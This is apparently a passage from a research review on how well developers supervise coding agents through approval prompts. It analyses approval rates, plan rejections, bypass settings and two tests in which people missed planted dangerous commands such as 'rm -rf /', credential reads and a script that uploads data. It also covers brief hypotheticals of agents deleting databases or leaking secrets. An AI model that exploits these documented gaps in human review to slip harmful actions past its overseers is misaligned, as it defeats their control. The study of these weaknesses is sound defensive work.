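In the Chrome experiment, the message was unrelated to the participants' task, and the researchers varied only when it appeared. At Facebook, the main change was that reports became more relevant to the developer's current work. The Chrome results suggest asking people when their minds are free, and Facebook's experience suggests asking while the relevant work is still fresh. A comment during code review meets both conditions, because submitting a change is a natural pause and the developer still remembers the code. Facebook's fix rates therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the pause and how much from the relevance of the reports.

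Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested timing in a coding tool more directly in a field study, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*. An AI assistant offered suggestions about code quality to 15 professional developers over five days of ordinary work. Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that appeared after a commit, when they had just recorded a finished piece of work. Of the 39 offers that appeared after they had declined an edit by the AI, they opened only 31% and dismissed 62%. This fits the idea that pauses between tasks are good times to interrupt, and *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) also found them the most effective time for a programming assistant to step in. But developers who have just rejected the AI's work also have a reason unrelated to timing to refuse more of it. The offers were also optional, so the opening rates are weak evidence of how carefully someone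 would judge a dangerous command.

### What this implies for an agent that stops to ask

None of these researchers varied the timing of a coding agent's approval prompts, so any prediction about them is an inference from other kinds of message. An agent that stops mid-task does not necessarily interrupt the user's own work, because some users are watching the agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% of the 203 developers surveyed said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

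In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded what 16 people did while an agent built a web tool or made a video for them. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds, and people left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits. They answered messages, shopped for a gift or browsed lunch menus, and many of those building web tools wanted to do other programming work. Participants could not tell in advance how long the agent would take or whether it would need them.

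Both lines of evidence predict that a developer who is watching the agent will answer a prompt fairly carefully, because the situation resembles waiting for a page to load and the prompt concerns the task the developer has in mind. They also predict that a developer who is halfway through another problem will give a worse answer. Dual-task interference should make it harder to recall what the command does, and the developer also has to reconstruct what the agent was doing and why. Facebook's developers could avoid that effort by ignoring a report, but ignoring an approval prompt stops the agent, so the easiest way to avoid the effort is to press yes.

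A tool could therefore hold a prompt until the user comes back to the agent or reaches a pause in their other work. This is safe as long as the command doesn't run in the meantime, but the agent may sit idle. The tool could also ask before the agent starts, while the user is still thinking about the request, for example by presenting a plan for approval. However, the plan may not include every command the agent later proposes.

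It would be a mistake for an agent to save all its questions for the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their errors. When the agents asked for confirmation at chosen intermediate points instead of only at the end, tasks took 13.54% less time, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early error can spoil the steps that follow, so a late check leaves more to redo. Some errors, such as deleting a database, may be impossible to repair, so the agent has to ask before it takes such an action, even if the user is busy.

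## Usage records from Claude Code and Kiro

The makers of two coding agents have published how often people approve prompts during real work. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. By August, its figure was 97%, so the share rejected had fallen from 7% to 3%. Anthropic gave no sample size or period for either figure, which makes the change hard to interpret. People may have become less careful, newer models may have proposed fewer actions worth rejecting, or the mix of users may have changed.

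*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a one-week sample of interactive sessions in the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command). Users approved 97.1% of these requests, so they turned down about 5 requests for every 1,000 tool calls.

The two tools have almost the same approval rate, but they request approval for different actions. Claude Code lists files without requesting approval. Giri and Raina quote an Amazon employee who had received 15 approval requests for "basic things like `ls`", the command that lists the files in a folder. A tool that requests approval for such commands will have a high approval rate even if its users read every request.

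Both companies published these figures while introducing automatic approval, and both treated them as a sign of a problem. Anthropic wrote that such a high rate suggests many users click through prompts without thinking, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

### What an approval rate cannot prove

Suppose that 5 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous actions. A perfect reviewer rejects those 5 and approves 99.5%. Someone who presses yes every time approves 100%, so the best and worst possible reviewers of danger differ by half a percentage point. The observed rate of 97% is lower than both, and very different reviewers could produce it:

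| Reviewer | Dangerous actions rejected (of 5) | Safe actions rejected (of 995) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches every danger, but is fussy | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Misses every danger | 0 | 30 | 97% |

People who approve 97% of prompts must be missing some dangerous actions if more than 3% of prompts are dangerous, but not otherwise. If 6% are dangerous, for example, they can reject at most half of the dangerous ones. In general, if people reject a share r of prompts and a share p is dangerous, the catch rate (the share of dangerous prompts they reject) is at most r/p. If p is smaller than r, this limit is above 100%, so the approval rate doesn't limit the catch rate.

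Nobody has published p for Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a rough point of reference from nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the actions and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is not an estimate of p, because many irreversible actions are what the user wanted and some reversible ones do harm. Many harmless actions also don't trigger a prompt, so dangerous actions should be more common among prompts than among all actions. Still, a value of p below 3% is easy to believe.

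The number of rejections is also a poor measure of how many dangers people noticed. Claude Code users can attach a comment when they reject a prompt, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues working. A developer might reject `npm test` because they want the agent to run only one of the tests, which lowers the approval rate even though the command was harmless. To measure the catch rate, someone has to know which prompts were dangerous, as Anthropic did when it planted a dangerous command among paid testers' prompts.

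### Why people reject more plans than commands

Anthropic supports its interpretation with a comparison within Claude Code. Users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This is evidence that users don't automatically approve every request. It is weaker evidence that they stop paying attention when asked to approve a command, because plans differ from commands in several other ways.

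First, a rejected plan is often a draft that the user has sent back for revision. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal but does not edit the source files. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists the answers a user can give to the finished plan. Two of them approve it and differ in how closely the user will supervise the edits. The only refusal is "No, keep planning", with which the user tells the agent what to change. If users started 100 tasks and eventually approved a plan for every one, a rejection rate of 39% would mean they had sent back about 64 drafts along the way, even if they found nothing dangerous in any of them.

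Some of these revisions are a matter of taste. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same large company as the researchers. They described planning as a negotiation. One would ask the agent why it needed two classes (units of code) or why it had laid out the folders in a certain way. Another gave up explaining when the plan kept missing the point, and wrote the central code by hand. A developer can reject a sound plan because they prefer another way to organise the program, whereas a command such as `npm test` leaves much less room for preference.

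Plans are also much rarer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs alongside their code. The agents made about two million tool calls, of which only 2,966, roughly one in 670, presented a finished plan. At that rate, users have little chance to become habituated. Yet 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted ended when the agent presented a plan. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and its next stop.) Baumann and colleagues conclude that people often redirect the agent just before it starts changing code. Some of these interruptions may be rejected plans, since a plain "no" to a permission prompt in Claude Code stops the turn, and a "no" to a plan may be logged similarly.

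A plan is also easier to judge, at least for someone who knows the project, because it states in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. If a plan leads to 60 actions, two minutes spent reading it works out to two seconds per action. The developer may not get another chance to object, because one of the options for approving the plan also switches the session to auto mode. By Herley's calculation, a sensible person would put more effort into the plan than into any single command. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't changed any code yet.

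So the 36-point gap reflects at least four things besides attention: taste, rarity, ease of reading and the value of a careful answer. Developers who ask for plans could also be more careful than those who don't. A cleaner test would randomly assign users to see the same dangerous step in either a plan or a command.

### Users who remove the prompts

The approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see, and many users have set up rules that reduce the number. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. A rule like `Bash(python:*)`, which allows every command that begins with `python`, is broader than it looks because a Python program can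 delete a folder or upload a password file just as a shell command can. An agent that writes its own programs could do either without a prompt.

If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had created a rule had one that lets the agent run almost anything. If they are shares of the people with rules, about 24% of active users had such a rule. Either way, the share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

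Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines people who turned off every prompt with people who turned off prompts only for a single command, such as `npm test`. A clearer figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions in the sample week started with `trust-all-tools`, which also lets the agent act without approval.

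These settings are better evidence than the approval rate that people find prompts a burden. Someone who approves a command quickly may have read it carefully and recognised it as safe, but someone who starts a session in bypass mode has decided in advance not to review anything. Giri and Raina quote a Kiro user who complained, "I am really tired of approving every single request." But people can be annoyed by prompts that they read properly, so the settings don't show how well these users were reviewing before they stopped.

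The usage records also don't show how much risk users took, because Anthropic's figure counts sessions in disposable containers together with sessions on laptops that have access to a company's servers. A few heavy users may account for many of the sessions.

The 97% approval rate includes few or no prompts from sessions in bypass mode. If the users most tired of prompts have turned them off, those who still answer them may be more careful than the average user. Allow rules remove prompts that people would have approved anyway, which should raise the share of rejections among the rest. But the rejection rate in Anthropic's accounts fell even as the share of users with rules grew.

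### Experienced users approve automatically and interrupt more

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic examined how supervision differs with experience, using interactive Claude Code sessions from people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

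Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. In its view, new users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have a better sense of when the agent needs them. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

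Users' reasons for interrupting partly support this. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, as someone watching the work would. But in 17%, the user found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. In another 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a dangerous action.

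A less reassuring interpretation is that experienced users have mostly stopped checking. Interruptions could still rise, because users who have turned off prompts can no longer reject them and have to interrupt instead. For example, a user who sees two prompts per turn and rejects 7% of prompts, the rate in the March account, rejects something in about 14% of turns. If they also interrupt 5% of turns, they intervene in up to 19%. A user without prompts who interrupts 9% of turns would intervene about half as often. The two prompts per turn are invented, and Anthropic may already count some rejections as interruptions, but the example shows that users can interrupt more often while supervising less overall.

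The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported on the study sceptically, with a subheading saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but it rose by only four interruptions per 100 turns, while the share of sessions without manual approval rose by 20 percentage points.

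Anthropic mentions two further explanations in a footnote. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input whoever supervises them. New users started out with prompts whether or not they preferred them, because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. The comparison is also between people at different stages, and not everyone goes on to reach 750 sessions. Doing so in the five months between the sign-up date and the study's publication took about five sessions a day, and such heavy users may have differed from the rest from the beginning.

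Evidence from outside Anthropic gives the watching explanation only limited support. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely monitored their agents in real time. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who checked its logs only glanced at them. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. The researchers suspect that close watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. The interviews conflict with the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which most developers said they watch the agent, although 17 interviews can't establish how common either habit is.

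In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. That is close to the rate for Anthropic's newest users, even though early adopters of a new logging tool are unlikely to be beginners. The rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Over much of that time, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% to over 50%. If people watched more closely as they delegated more, interruptions should have become more common, unless the agents were also making fewer mistakes.

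But these users still checked the agent's work. After roughly 46% of their own messages to the agent, they came back with a correction, a refusal or a report that something didn't work. The share was about the same when the agent had written nearly everything. A language model assigned these labels, and it agreed with human judges on whether a message was an objection in 79 of 100 test cases, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Still, the high rate suggests that people may let the agent finish and then inspect the result, rather than watch it throughout or give up on checking. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers also discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of supervision. How thoroughly they reviewed it depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

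Developers can review code after the agent writes it and discard a bad edit before anyone uses it, but reviewing afterwards is too late for a command that deletes a database or emails customers. Watching the agent work may not help much either. The median turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds, and without an approval prompt, a command starts as soon as the agent issues it. A command such as `rm -rf` may delete files before a developer can read it and press Escape.

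## Two tests of whether people catch a dangerous command

Two tests in 2026 measured the share of dangerous commands that people catch, which cannot be measured from usage records. Both showed people commands that the organisers had already classified. Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into the ordinary prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers, who blocked 13.6% of these commands. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Unlike Anthropic's testers, who had no warning, the players knew that some of the commands were dangerous.

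### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment, so they were not working on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

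The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands. Allowing for chance variation in a sample of this size, the 95% interval around 13.6% runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

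| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have blocked 943, so adding the person to auto mode raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a person would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one command that auto mode would have let through. At five seconds per prompt, this would take more than 240 hours.

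The gain is small partly because people and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for both to catch because they were less obviously dangerous.

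### The decline from 17% to 5%

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This relative drop of about 70% is consistent with approval fatigue. But testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so tiring within the session can explain at most about 12 percentage points of the 95% miss rate later on.

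It explains even less of the overall result. If the early rate had held throughout, the testers would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. The extra 36 are only 4% of the 910 commands they approved.

These figures limit only the effect of repetition within one session. Even the early testers may have answered several prompts before the dangerous one, and in the brain scans of people looking at warnings, activity had already dropped at the second showing. Some testers may also have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, formed by using coding agents or by years of other dialog boxes. Both effects could have contributed to the 83% that testers missed early on.

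The testers' performance declined about as fast as the students' did in the three-week phone trial by Vance and colleagues. Between the early and late prompts, the testers' odds of blocking fell from about 0.20 to 0.05, a factor of 3.9. The model fitted to the phone trial gives the same factor for 50 warnings. The close match is partly luck, since Anthropic's "early" and "50 or more" are loose categories and the phone warnings were spread over weeks. The two groups differed much more in their starting rates than in how fast they declined. The students rejected 87% of the risky apps at first, after passing a quiz on which permissions to refuse, while the testers had no such preparation and started at 17%.

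The decline may also be partly an artefact. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Random timing would make the two groups comparable, but Anthropic does not report how the timing was chosen. A command can follow 50 other prompts only in a long enough session, and people who approve without reading may get through more prompts. The late group could then contain more careless people, which would lower the catch rate even if no individual became less careful. Anthropic does not give the size of the late group either. If it had 200 people, 5% would be only ten.

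### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had no project of their own at risk, whereas a developer who lets an agent delete the wrong folder may lose a week's work. Like some participants in the older laboratory studies of browser warnings, the testers may have felt safe enough to click through. They may also have believed that the evaluation measured how fast they finished the coding work, which would have given them a reason to hurry through the prompts.

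Other features of the design should have made the command easier to catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful. The planted command also replaced one that the agent had proposed for the task, so it probably had little to do with what the agent was doing. Anyone following the work could have noticed that the command was out of place as well as dangerous. The mismatch may also have helped auto mode, which checks, among other things, whether an action fits the user's request.

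It is unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the article and "paid developers" in a chart caption. Someone who tests software for a living may rarely use a command line, so the experiment alone cannot separate lack of skill from inattention.

Anthropic also didn't publish the testers' false-alarm rate, so their catch rate of 13.6% is compatible with very different levels of ability. If they blocked 13.6% of the safe commands too, their d′, the measure of sensitivity, would be zero. If they blocked 3% of the safe commands, it would be about 0.8. If they blocked one in 1,000, it would be about 2.0, meaning they could distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones fairly well but rarely blocked any command.

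Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because the article reporting it also announced that auto mode would replace prompts as the default. The company has not published the list of commands, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were all clearly dangerous. The software developer Simon Willison wrote the next day that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's other safety claims, especially those about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

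None of these problems is likely to reverse the ranking, because the testers would have needed to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode. But the problems make 13.6% a poor estimate of what developers catch in their own projects. The true figure could be much higher if developers take more care with code they depend on, or lower if they have answered thousands of prompts.

### A one-minute game with many threats

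In Wauters's game, an imaginary coding agent proposes one command after another for 60 seconds, and the player approves or denies each. Players lose points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command. The game also freezes for a couple of seconds after an error, so players find out at once that they were wrong.

More than 40,000 plays produced 409,000 decisions, or about ten per play. Each decision took about six seconds, including the time lost to freezes. About 34% of the commands were threats, so a typical play contained three or four. The average player caught 66.3% of the threats. Without the 7% of players who approved every prompt, the average would be about 71%.

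Wauters divided the 37 threats in the game into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Scheduling a hidden command to run again later | 23.8% |
| Sending out data or running outside code | Contacting an unknown server, installing a package with a deceptively familiar name | 33.4% |
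| Reaching outside the project | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which displays the keys to an Amazon cloud account | 35.0% |

The average player missed one in three threats, which is close to the miss rate for the worst category. This average gives every play equal weight, however long or short, so players probably approved a somewhat smaller share of all threats.

Players can easily achieve a high catch rate by blocking everything. In total, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five of the safe commands. The other 14.4% also stopped much of the agent's legitimate work. Some of them blocked every command, for which the game awards the title "Human Bottleneck".

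Players also blocked some safe commands very often. They blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build will recreate. They also blocked 43% of the commands that ended a process to free a network port, and 59% of those that told the package manager npm to download from an internal server. Players blocked 88% of the obviously destructive commands, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 as a rough measure of how well they could tell those commands from `rm -rf dist/`. Many seem to have reacted to `rm -rf` without considering which folder followed it.

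Some of the answers are debatable. The game treats `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a shell's settings file, as a threat because many developers keep passwords for online services in that file. Others keep nothing secret there, and 45.9% of players approved the command. Similarly, a player who does not know the company cannot tell whether `npm.internal` is its own server. Developers would know some of these facts on a real project, so some of what the game counts as error comes from players lacking that knowledge.

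Players missed `npm run analyze` more often than any other threat, approving it 64.7% of the time. `npm run` starts a script stored in the project's files, and players can't tell from the script's name what it contains. The game displayed the contents in the agent's log, just above the prompt. The script ran a normal analysis and then sent the output to an outside server. Players approved this and two similar `npm run` commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other threats in the same category. Wauters concludes that players may not have read the log closely. Others may have read it and seen nothing wrong, because tools often upload reports and a player with six seconds has little time to consider where this one was going.

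Players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end of the minute. Scale X's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the post that introduced the game, attributes the decline to fatigue. In the later analysis, Wauters also considers that players may have rushed to answer a few more commands before time ran out. Rushing is at least as plausible an explanation, since ten commands are few compared with the 50 that Anthropic's late testers had answered.

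The players chose to take part, and many probably came from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where the game attracted attention. One person could play many times and learn the commands. A few players also sent invented scores directly to the game's server, including one for reviewing 465 commands in 60 seconds, but these would hardly change averages over 40,000 plays.

### Comparing the testers with the players

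The players caught nearly five times as large a share of the threats as the testers did. The difference grows if the comparison covers only obvious threats. Players blocked 88% of the obviously destructive commands they saw, while testers blocked 13.6% of theirs, which Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. The players had only about six seconds per command.

Both groups knew that they were in some kind of test, but only the players knew what the test was about. This suggests that most of the testers' misses came from not looking for danger. A simple formula shows how strong the inference is:

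catch rate = share of people who consider the command × share of those who then block it

If the testers recognised danger as well as the players recognised obvious threats, 88% of those who considered the command would have blocked it, which means only about 15% considered it. If they did only as well as the players did overall, with a catch rate of 66%, about 21% considered it. But if the testers knew so little about shell commands that only 30% of those who considered it would have blocked it, 45% considered it. Inattention is a larger cause than failure to recognise the danger in the first two cases, and the two causes are comparable in the third.

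Lack of skill alone probably does not explain the result. Every tester would have had to consider the command, and six out of seven would have had to miss a clear danger, which is hard to believe of people hired for a coding study. Lack of skill also would not explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because people do not forget what a command does after answering 50 prompts, although a different mix of people in the late group could have lowered the rate.

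The comparison is seriously limited because the two tests differed in much more than whether people were alert. The players saw a threat in every third prompt, whereas the testers saw only one per session. In the visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, rarity raised the miss rate by 23 percentage points, so it might account for a large part of the 53-point gap between the testers and the players. The players also got immediate feedback, which improved detection in earlier visual search research when combined with frequent targets.

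Nobody has shown the same commands to both groups, either. Hacker News readers who choose to play a security game may know more about commands than testers hired by a vendor. Players also had good reason to be suspicious, because they lost points for missing a threat but lost no files for blocking a safe command. The gap between the groups is too large to dismiss, but nobody can reliably calculate how much of it is due to expectation, rarity, feedback, skill or the choice of commands.

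The differences within the game are better evidence about skill, because all the players were alert and faced the same mix of threats. They approved 12% of the obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that reached outside the project. Expectation cannot explain this difference, and the length of the text cannot either, at least for `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which takes a second or two to read. A player who approved it probably did not know what the file contains, or did not think of reading a file as dangerous. The cause is less clear for `npm run analyze`, because players had to both look at the log and understand it.

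### The same code with and without a security instruction

A randomised experiment on code review avoids many of these problems, although it did not involve commands. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review about 160 lines of code that registered users for a website. Of the reviewers, 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The code contained two security flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break.

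Reviewers were randomly assigned to four groups. One group received no special instructions, and the other three were asked to look for security problems. Of those three, one also got a general checklist of 22 questions, and another got a checklist of seven questions that all applied to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
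|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Across both flaws, reviewers without instructions caught 8 of a possible 66 (12%), while those given only an instruction to look for security problems caught 44 of 82 (54%). One sentence of instruction therefore more than quadrupled the catch rate, with the same code and no training or feedback. Reviewers had to identify the actual flaw, so objecting to everything could not have produced this result.

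The instruction may have helped by telling reviewers what mattered, as well as by making them more alert. Reviewers usually look for many things at once, such as whether code is readable and well organised. Three of the uninstructed reviewers said that finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility. Anthropic's testers may also have thought that judging the agent's commands was not their job, because they had joined a coding study and nobody had told them otherwise.

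About half of the instructed reviewers still missed each flaw, though somewhat fewer missed MD5. The checklists named the right topics but did not significantly improve the results. Reviewers' explanations suggest that the remaining misses had different causes. Among those who had the instruction but no checklist, seven said they missed MD5 because they lacked knowledge or experience. Six said they had overlooked the password in the log, and four said they missed it because they lacked knowledge. The only uninstructed reviewer who found the password worked at a bank that warns its staff about writing sensitive information to logs.

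Participants gave these explanations after Braz and colleagues had revealed the flaws, and they may have preferred some excuses to others. But the pattern makes sense, because a reader can discover that a password ends up in a log by following it through the code, but has to know already that MD5 is unsafe. Dangerous commands differ in the same way. A developer who knows `rm` can work out what `rm -rf /` will do by reading it carefully, but recognising a package with a deceptively familiar name requires knowing the genuine one.

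Reviewers who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, and those who reported longer interruptions were less likely to find it. Neither relationship was significant for the MD5 flaw. This would fit if finding the password took sustained attention and finding the MD5 flaw mainly took knowledge, but the study did not randomly assign review time or interruptions.

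### Skill with a coding agent, and how long an alert lasts

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check a coding agent's work. Each of the 36 participants used the agent to write six short Python programs. Two were correct. Two had a visible fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The other two had a silent defect that broke a stated requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, so a pass did not prove that a program was correct.

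Participants found and fixed 39% of the silent defects. The share rose with self-rated Python skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the trend supports the idea that ability limits what a reviewer can catch. Participants who missed a defect often checked the program, but with general tests that could not reveal the problem. Some saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

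Participants also rarely realized that they had missed a silent defect. In 79% of these cases, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five. The time they spent on a program was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had caught its defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on programs whose defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those whose defects they missed, although some of the difference must be time spent on the repair itself.

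The visible faults acted as natural alerts by showing participants that the agent could be wrong. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues had expected the effect to be strongest on the next task, and the difference remained significant after they adjusted for program difficulty. But the difference is based on 18 people, and participants as a whole did no better on silent defects after a visible fault than before one.

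Braz and colleagues tested their instruction on a single review that began moments later, so its effect may not last through a day of prompts. If one correct program is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure, a reminder at the start of a session would do little to help people catch a dangerous command that arrives after 50 harmless ones.

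## What developers say about how they answer prompts

Anthropic's testers and the browser game's players had no project of their own to protect. Surveys and interviews cover the prompts that developers answer in ordinary work, and can show who answers without reading and why. However, developers may not know, or may not want to admit, how closely they read.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

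The November 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues asked the same people how they review an agent's code and how they approve its actions. The researchers recruited users of coding agents in August and September through social media posts, referrals, and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Participants could earn US$6 for a valid response, and most of the 583 submissions were unusable.

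The researchers first removed 122 submissions, including duplicates, incomplete answers and five from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. They then dropped 251 responses from the social media group that had taken less than 13 minutes, about half the typical time in their pilot. Finally, they inspected 38 suspicious responses and rejected seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". This left 203 developers, half of whom used agents daily. The time limit may also have removed some real developers who hurry through questions and may hurry through approval prompts too.

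For the main measure, developers rated how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% answered "often" or "very often". By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. Wu and colleagues treat these answers as reports of a habit rather than as mistakes, since a developer has little reason to study a familiar, low-risk command.

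Of the 202 people who answered the question about code review, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This gap is too small to distinguish from chance, because samples of this size would differ by at least this much about 38% of the time even if the two groups had identical habits. The odds ratio for approving without close review, comparing careful reviewers with the others, is 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 1.42, which includes 1 (no difference).

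The survey doesn't rule out a real difference between careful reviewers and the others either. If 67% of the others often approve some actions without reading the prompt closely, an odds ratio of 0.41 would mean that about 45% of careful reviewers do the same. But allowing for chance, the careful reviewers' own share is between about 52% and 70%. If carelessness were a general trait, people who read code closely should mostly read prompts closely too, yet at least half of them often approve some actions without doing so.

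Wu and colleagues point out that answering an approval prompt differs from reviewing code. In code review, developers check finished work, which they can look at again later. To answer a prompt, they have to predict what an action will do, often in the middle of a task. Some of the effects, such as a deleted database or a leaked password, may never appear in the code.

Developers seem to have consistent habits in how they answer prompts. Of those surveyed, 64% often approved at least one of the seven types of action without close review. If their habits for the different types were unrelated, the figure would be 81% even if only 21% did so for each type. The same people must therefore tend to skip the reading for several types.

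Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 activities, such as planning and testing, with how often developers approved each of the seven types of action without close review. The two were positively related in 48 of the 77 comparisons and negatively related in none. More autonomy was not associated with more safeguards. The questions about autonomy and approval may partly measure the same thing, although autonomy in documentation and research was unrelated to how people answered prompts.

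One habit of code review did go with closer reading of prompts. The 56% of developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line displays of what has changed in the code, less often approved four types of action without close review:

- reading passwords or other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer, proprietary or regulated data
- changing deployment, database or production settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

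The differences were moderate. If one developer is picked at random from each group, the one who inspects diffs is 25 to 33 percentage points more likely to be the stricter of the two. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, which would make the prompt's content part of the problem. But developers who choose to read diffs may already be more attentive or more skilled. Not all careful habits went with strictness. Developers who consulted documentation during code review were more likely to let agents read sensitive files without close review.

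### Knowing about the risks

Among the developers, 68% were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking passwords and other secrets, and 62% about agents running unsafe commands. Their most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions.

Developers who knew of problems with agents reported less careful review. Of those surveyed, 73% knew of a case in which an agent had caused a security or privacy problem, or of a worrying practice such as writing passwords into code. In this group, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The first group's odds of doing so were about three times as high (95% interval 1.5 to 6.4).

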